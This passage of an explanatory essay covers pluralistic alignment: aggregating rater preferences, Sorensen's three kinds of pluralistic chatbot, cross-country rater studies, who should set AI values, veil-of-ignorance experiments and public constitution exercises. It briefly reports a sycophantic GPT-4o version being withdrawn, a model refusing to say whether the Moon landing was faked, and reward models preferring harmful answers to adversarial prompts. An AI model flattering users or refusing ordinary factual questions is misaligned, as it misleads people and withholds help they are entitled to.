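Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from customers who are mostly well-off. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Suppose the information makes 80 per cent of users 1 point worse off each, because it wastes their time, and makes the other 20 per cent 20 points better off each. Including it raises the average by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but four out of five raters choose the answer without it.

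A proof shows that no method using only comparisons can always find the option with the highest average. Asking people how strongly they feel would help the poorer students, but it would also give more power to anyone who has, or claims to have, extreme preferences.

They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which makes disagreement visible. They tested it on data that combined ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model gave that answer the higher score 25 per cent of the time. Using the bottom of each answer's range instead reduced this to 13 per cent, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. This method comes close to giving the harshest judgement a veto. That makes sense for bomb-making instructions, but it would also block any reply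 about religion that a few raters hated.

### Three kinds of pluralistic chatbot

A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the answer that wins the vote. Sorensen and colleagues define three alternatives.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. If a man asks whether to move his mother into a care home, the model could explain the case for professional care, the case for looking after her himself, and the view that children have a duty to their parents. This approach can create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population would agree with it, so a popular medical myth could qualify unless a rule excludes it.

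A *steerable* model adopts a perspective that someone has specified. A Catholic could ask for advice in line with Church teaching and get it. The danger is stereotyping. If asked what Catholics think about contraception, the model might report only the Church's official position, although many Catholics use contraceptives. Somebody also has to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

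A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70 per cent of a city's residents favour a new tram line, so do 70 per cent of the residents the model simulates, which makes it useful for testing a survey. The same model could be dangerous as an adviser. If one person in ten would tell a diabetic to stop taking insulin, one in ten of the model's replies would give the same advice.

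Sorensen and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models less representative. They compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of Americans, using a distance that is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance was 0.36 before this training and 0.52 after. Most of the other models they tested also moved away from the human distribution. This shift is a drawback for simulating a survey, but may be an improvement in a model that gives medical advice.

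Overton pluralism fits Rawls's account of disagreement well, because the chatbot can describe reasonable views without endorsing one. It helps the city much less, because a balanced description of three programmes doesn't settle which to fund. With steering, someone still has to decide who gives the instructions. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that even a transparent system that performs almost perfectly can serve one group at the expense of others. He concludes that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering.

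### How raters differ by country and group

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they held about 8,000 conversations, many about personal values or controversial topics, with 21 language models. Each person saw up to four replies to their first message and rated them on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect" that showed no numbers.

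Model rankings varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than overall, a Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy was important, but their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values varied widely, with an average of 54 out of 100.

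Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. In the American sample, the models picked by 100 white raters had higher average ratings across the whole population than those picked by 100 representative raters, but were worse for people who were not white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would therefore have preferred the all-white panel.

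Even the most popular model was American participants' top choice only 45 per cent of the time when its reply was among those shown. The models are now old, and the participants were English-speaking online workers, so the rankings matter less than the disagreement. A better model might please more people but would not remove disputes about abortion or religion.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests. The researchers had written or selected some of these replies to express secular or traditional values, or to favour either self-expression or security. People's preferences varied widely in all five countries. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English,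 nearly all of their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of the models' replies included only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

That figure depends on two broad dimensions of value and on another language model's classification of the replies. The classifier was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time on examples with known answers. The finding still matters for training, because raters can only choose from the replies they are shown. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four replies generated in the usual way included a traditional reply. If a grieving believer sees four secular replies, we can't tell from her choice whether she wanted a religious one.

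### Tests of pluralistic methods

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple remedy. They asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", instead of generating each reply separately. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-minded reply rose from 30 to 53 per cent. All four training methods they tried then learned people's differing preferences much better. One model prompted this way did better than ordinary replies from 21 models. The researchers used the method to collect about 233,000 comparisons, which they have made public. The method gives raters a wider choice but does not determine how to combine their answers, and under a Borda count the extra replies can change the winner.

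In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well chatbots represent the range of public opinion. They surveyed 1,208 people, a representative sample of the American population, on 60 questions and grouped their views into clusters. A reply's score is the share of those clusters that it represents. The eight models tested had average scores between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 the highest, so a typical reply left out more than half of the main viewpoints.

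A perfect score is not always desirable, because a cluster may hold a false belief and a user may want a short answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore recommends also measuring what share of the views in a reply people hold or find defensible. Otherwise, a chatbot could raise its score by listing as many views as possible.

Scores also depend on what counts as representing a view. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested whether models mentioned the values that favour each choice in a clinical decision, weighted by how doctors responded. The average score was 0.85. This does not show that chatbots are more pluralistic about medicine, because mentioning a value is much easier than presenting a viewpoint so that the people who hold it feel represented.

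The main difficulty with steerable models is telling a faithful change from an exaggerated one. A model told to answer as an Indian farmer will answer differently, but the change may come from a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which different groups largely agree, because a model that invents differences there is producing a caricature. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's own way of reaching decisions. In one field, models that differed greatly in how well they did this matched the organisation's decisions about equally often, so counting correct decisions would not have revealed which values the models were applying.

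Matching a population's overall distribution can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that half the population prefers A, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Small groups are also hard to check, because a survey of 1,000 people may include only a handful of older Muslim women.

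Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026. Only 29 both stated a pluralistic aim and tested it against data from a defined group of people. Four of these concerned the range of viewpoints in a model's replies, and all four used a general population. They found none that compared this range between countries, or that tested whether replies covered the range of views within a group such as a religious minority.

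## Who has the authority to decide

A city can find out what every group of residents values and still not know who should choose between job placement, pain clinics and neighbourhood groups. Knowing the most about what is good for people does not by itself give someone the right to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund suggests a reply to experts who claim power because they are right: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows it would add years to their life. Similarly, a newly elected councillor who knows little about chronic pain still has the right to vote on the clinics' budget.

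Knowledge still matters, because people have less reason to accept a procedure that keeps producing terrible decisions, however fair it is. Who has the right to decide also depends on the decision. A patient has the right to decide about her own operation because it is her body, but no single resident has that right over the city's budget.

### Five candidates

Developers have a claim to decide because a chatbot needs default values before anyone can use it, and they know best what training can change. They can also correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Newspapers and churches choose their values without a vote, and people who dislike those values can go elsewhere. This defence of developers weakens as fewer companies serve more people, and it fails for a jobseeker whose employment service has bought the system, because she can't choose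 another.

The main objection to letting developers decide is that nobody chose them for this role, and some answers are more profitable for them than others. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that a small group of developers chose the "constitution" that Anthropic used to train Claude at the time. This was a list of written principles, drawn partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The principles may have been good, but the public had no vote on them. In a survey Anthropic published, only 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

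Philosophers who follow Rawls disagree about whether his principles of justice apply to companies. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some apply them only to institutions that can legally coerce people, and others to institutions whose effects are profound enough. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might well qualify on the second view.

Individual users have the best claim to decide matters that mainly affect them, partly because they want such different things. In the interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 11.7 per cent of people worried that AI was too restricted and 10.8 per cent that it was too agreeable. No single default could satisfy both complaints, but a setting that users control might. But private choices also affect other people. One South Korean interviewee had talked to Claude instead of a friend when their relationship was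 strained, later called this "a stupid choice", and lost the friend. A different setting might have helped the interviewee, but the friend, who was also affected, had no control over it.

Experts know things that users and voters usually don't, such as whether a questionnaire measures depression. Without them, the public might pick a measure that misses what it cares about. But a medical degree doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much relief from pain is worth compared with a longer life. NICE, the body that advises the British health service, recognised this in 2002, when it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council advised on the social values behind NICE's decisions, such as whether a patient's age should count, and NICE kept the final say.

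Governments can set the same rules for every company, so a firm that makes its product less compulsive does not lose customers to competitors with more compulsive products. In a democracy, voters can also remove the people who made the rules. But a government could impose its own idea of a good life, and it has more power to enforce that idea than any company has.

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services illustrate the benefit and the danger of letting a government decide. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred companies from designing such services to replace people's social lives or make users dependent. It required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required a human to take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. It also required training data to reflect "core socialist values". Parents in many countries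 would welcome the reminders, but a Chinese citizen who objects to the required values cannot vote out the government that chose them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce certain risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The law sets no score to maximise, which leaves people free to pursue different ideas of a good life. But each platform makes the first assessment of its own risks, so it also chooses how to measure them. In practice, this gives the platform back some of the authority that the law took away, though outside auditors check its work and the European Commission can impose fines.

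The strongest argument for letting the affected public decide is that they have to live with the results. They also often notice harms that outsiders miss. But it is hard to decide who belongs to this group. A social media feed affects its users, their families and, through politics, people who have never opened it. The public cannot settle the question by a vote, because someone must first decide who may vote.

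A narrower project can avoid much of this difficulty. In *Democratising Measurement* (2022), Anna Alexandrova and the social scientist Mark Fabian describe how they designed a measure of thriving with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship. Researchers, the charity's staff and people who had experienced hardship worked out together what thriving meant for people in financial hardship, instead of applying a general index. The clients therefore helped define what was measured, not just how the questionnaire was worded. The resulting measure suits a charity deciding how to help its own clients, but it would be less useful for comparing them with everyone else.

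### Three routes to fair principles

Since each candidate has a partial claim to authority, a fair procedure might matter more than finding the right decision-maker. Iason Gabriel describes three ways to reach principles for AI that people with different beliefs could accept.

In an *overlapping consensus*, people accept the same principle for different reasons. A Christian may oppose torture because life is sacred, and a utilitarian because torture causes suffering. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which have justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, do not help a city choose between jobs and clinics. Rights to work or healthcare would help more, but fewer people accept them.

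People can also agree on a principle but mean different things by it. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but that interpretations of these principles differed widely. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa and Central Asia were under-represented.

Gabriel's second route is to consider what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, Rawls's thought experiment in which they know neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs. Because they cannot favour themselves, the principles they choose should be fair. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

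Even behind the veil, people could disagree, for example about the earlier choice between raising one miserable person's life satisfaction by 2 points and raising three contented people's by 1 point each. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four has an expected gain of 0.5 points from the first action and 0.75 from the second. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil would maximise the expected gain, so they would choose the second. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position, so they would choose the first.

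The third route, *social choice*, combines people's actual views. A system could add up preferences continuously, or the public could discuss and vote on the system's basic principles. Both methods face the problems Arrow identified, but a vote has an advantage over the veil of ignorance. A philosopher can work out what people would accept if they did not know who they were, but nobody has actually accepted it. Voters take part in a real decision, which gives even those who lose some reason to respect the result.

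### Experiments behind the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested Rawls's idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different quality, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, though the researchers told participants this in only one of the studies. The participant then chose a principle for the assistant, either to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the people with the best fields, or to help those who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they would get, and others had to choose before they found out.

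In four of the five studies, people behind the veil, who did not know their field, were more likely to choose to help the worst-off than people who knew it. In the second study, with 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. The exception was a study that labelled the principles "A" and "B" and showed their effects only in charts. People may need to read what a principle means before the veil makes them think about fairness.

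The researchers then assigned everyone a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. In the second study, 66 per cent of the people in this position who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible and now stood to lose by it, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the others kept their choice.

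Three of the five studies found that choices made behind the veil were more durable. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness predicted their choices behind the veil far better than their politics or attitude to risk did. This is good evidence that hiding people's positions from them makes them fairer when they share out something everyone wants.

The veil-of-ignorance studies are weaker evidence about well-being, because every tree in the harvest was worth the same to everyone. Rawls's veil also hides people's moral beliefs, which no experimenter can do. A devout participant choosing between the general and the Christian flourishing scores would still know she was devout. The studies offered only two principles, and in the basic version the most anyone could earn from the harvest was £1.50. People might be less generous when their own medical care is at stake.

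### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the third route on a real language model. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

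To stop a majority from simply outvoting everyone else, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. In this invented example, group A contains 80 per cent of the participants:

| Statement | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
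|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 60% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The first statement wins on a simple count, but the second scores higher on group-aware consensus because both groups like it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the threshold at about 0.72, so the second statement would have passed and the first would not.

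The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality, accessibility and what a chatbot should do, and less on what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

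On political questions, the public model's answers were slightly less like those of real Americans than the answers of the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, whichever political group the researchers used for comparison. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, as a principle of impartiality might require. A model can therefore follow rules the public wrote without giving the answers the public would give. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, however, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

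Participants in the exercise helped to write a whole constitution, but Anthropic decided how much of it to use. In its model card for Claude 3 (2024), the company reported adding one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI began with pilots involving about 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes it made to its Model Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes another exercise that August, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts on which good behaviour is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and explained their ranking.

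A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it compares people with one model's interpretation of a document that leaves a lot open. The model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, which might partly explain the agreement.

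Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. A refusal like this can be reasonable. For example, someone who ranks a single political message may not consider the effect of a campaign sending millions of them, each adapted to its reader.

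OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, and it acknowledges that so much automation may weaken the process's legitimacy. Participants influenced the Model Spec but could not approve or block a change, so OpenAI overstates their role when it says elsewhere that mechanisms like this help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

### The Habermas Machine

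Discussion can change people's minds, unlike rankings and votes, which record what they already think. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by discussing a question freely and rationally.

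Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views were often more similar after the discussion. Successful statements reflected the majority's position but also included points from people who disagreed. The researchers reproduced the main results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

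A preference of 56 per cent is modest, though a machine can serve thousands more groups at once than human mediators can. Agreement is also not always an improvement, since a group can agree on a mistake. Nothing outside the experiment changed, because no council or company had promised to act on the statements. If one did, people would have a reason to manipulate the mediator, and whoever trained it would have some influence over what counted as common ground.

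### Being heard without deciding

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Other Claude-based tools sorted their answers into categories. The largest group, 18.8 per cent, mainly wanted AI to help them do better work, while 13.7 per cent wanted it to help them grow or feel better as people. Almost 22 per cent feared losing autonomy.

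Interviews can reveal things that a ranking of four replies would miss. Many interviewees began by asking for help with their email and, when asked why, said they wanted more time with their families. But the interviewees had no vote, and Anthropic did not commit to changing anything. Anthropic says the answers inform how it builds Claude and pointed it towards new research, including its study of users' well-being. The 1,002 Americans had more power over their experimental model than the 80,508 interviewees had over Claude, because a published rule turned the Americans' votes into the text used to train it.

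### Who asks, who answers and who is missing

In all of these company exercises, the sponsor chose the questions. OpenAI selected the prompts, and Anthropic's interviewer asked for people's hopes before their fears. Huang and colleagues removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because new principles could not give a chatbot that ability. This made technical sense, but it also removed a view about what the chatbot ought to be able to do. Participants could discuss how a model should behave, but not whether the company should release it. Letting people submit their own statements reduces the sponsor's influence, and participants submitted most of the statements in the American exercise.

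The participants also differed from the people these systems affect. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the American population by age, sex, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. They also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. Anthropic interviewed only existing Claude users, including about 23,000 in North America and 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, although sub-Saharan Africa has roughly three times North America's population. Anthropic's interviews had about 80 times as many participants as the American exercise, but the larger sample does not make up for the people missing from it.

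Group-aware consensus gives some protection against majorities, but only to groups that the software finds. Suppose it finds two groups, and wheelchair users, who make up 3 per cent of each, all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement still scores 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, far above the threshold. A system can protect small minorities better by guaranteeing some rights that no vote can override, but then someone has to choose those rights, and a majority may resent them.

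Some affected people cannot take part, such as small children, people with severe dementia and those not yet born. Others could take part but have little access to the process. LaCroix cites predictive policing, where the communities that the software affects most are the least able to correct it. Advocates can speak for absent people, although a parent and a children's charity may disagree about what a child needs. Even if a company ran it fairly, a vote among a feed's users would leave out many of the people the feed harms.

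### Making a decision easier to challenge

None of the procedures avoids all these objections, so it matters a great deal whether people can challenge a decision afterwards. LaCroix argues that alignment needs institutions through which affected communities can contest and reshape a system's objectives over time. Suppose the city lets a system divide its health budget to maximise life satisfaction, and a woman loses her place at a pain clinic because she has adapted to her pain and reports being fairly satisfied.

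To challenge the decision, she first has to know that the system exists, what it maximises and which alternatives the city rejected. Showing her that the program calculated her score correctly would not answer her complaint, which is that satisfaction is the wrong measure of her need. Nobody asked the Austrian courts that kind of question in the jobseekers' case. She also needs to be able to appeal to someone who did not design the system and who can suspend its decision, order a review of the objective and require the city to give reasons if the city changes nothing.

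Companies offer less than this. Huang et al. and OpenAI both published their data, so outsiders can check how they used people's answers, but this gives nobody a right to a reply. On the page for *The Model Spec Feedback*, OpenAI now says that the form is closed and that the company will go on announcing changes to the document. People who read about a change there cannot use the form to object to it.

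A decision is easier to revise if it expires unless someone renews it. The city could approve the objective for two years and state in advance what evidence would count against it, such as more untreated pain among people who report high satisfaction. Someone other than the system's operator should collect that evidence. The city should also keep its old clinics running on a small scale, because the decision would be hard to reverse once the staff have left. These safeguards cost money and slow down good decisions as well as bad ones. They are most worthwhile when mistakes would be hard to undo, and less so for choices that are easy to change, such as the tone of a chatbot's jokes.

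Laukkonen and colleagues recommend having many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. A mosque, a patients' group and a city could then each adapt a system within limits set by law, and people could compare the results. This would prevent a single mistake from reaching everyone, but it could also give communities too much power over dissenters, who would need a way to leave or to appeal to someone outside.

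After two years, residents may have adapted to a worse health service, so a review should not rely on their approval alone. The city could compare their answers with those of people in places that never adopted the system, and read the objections residents raised at the start.
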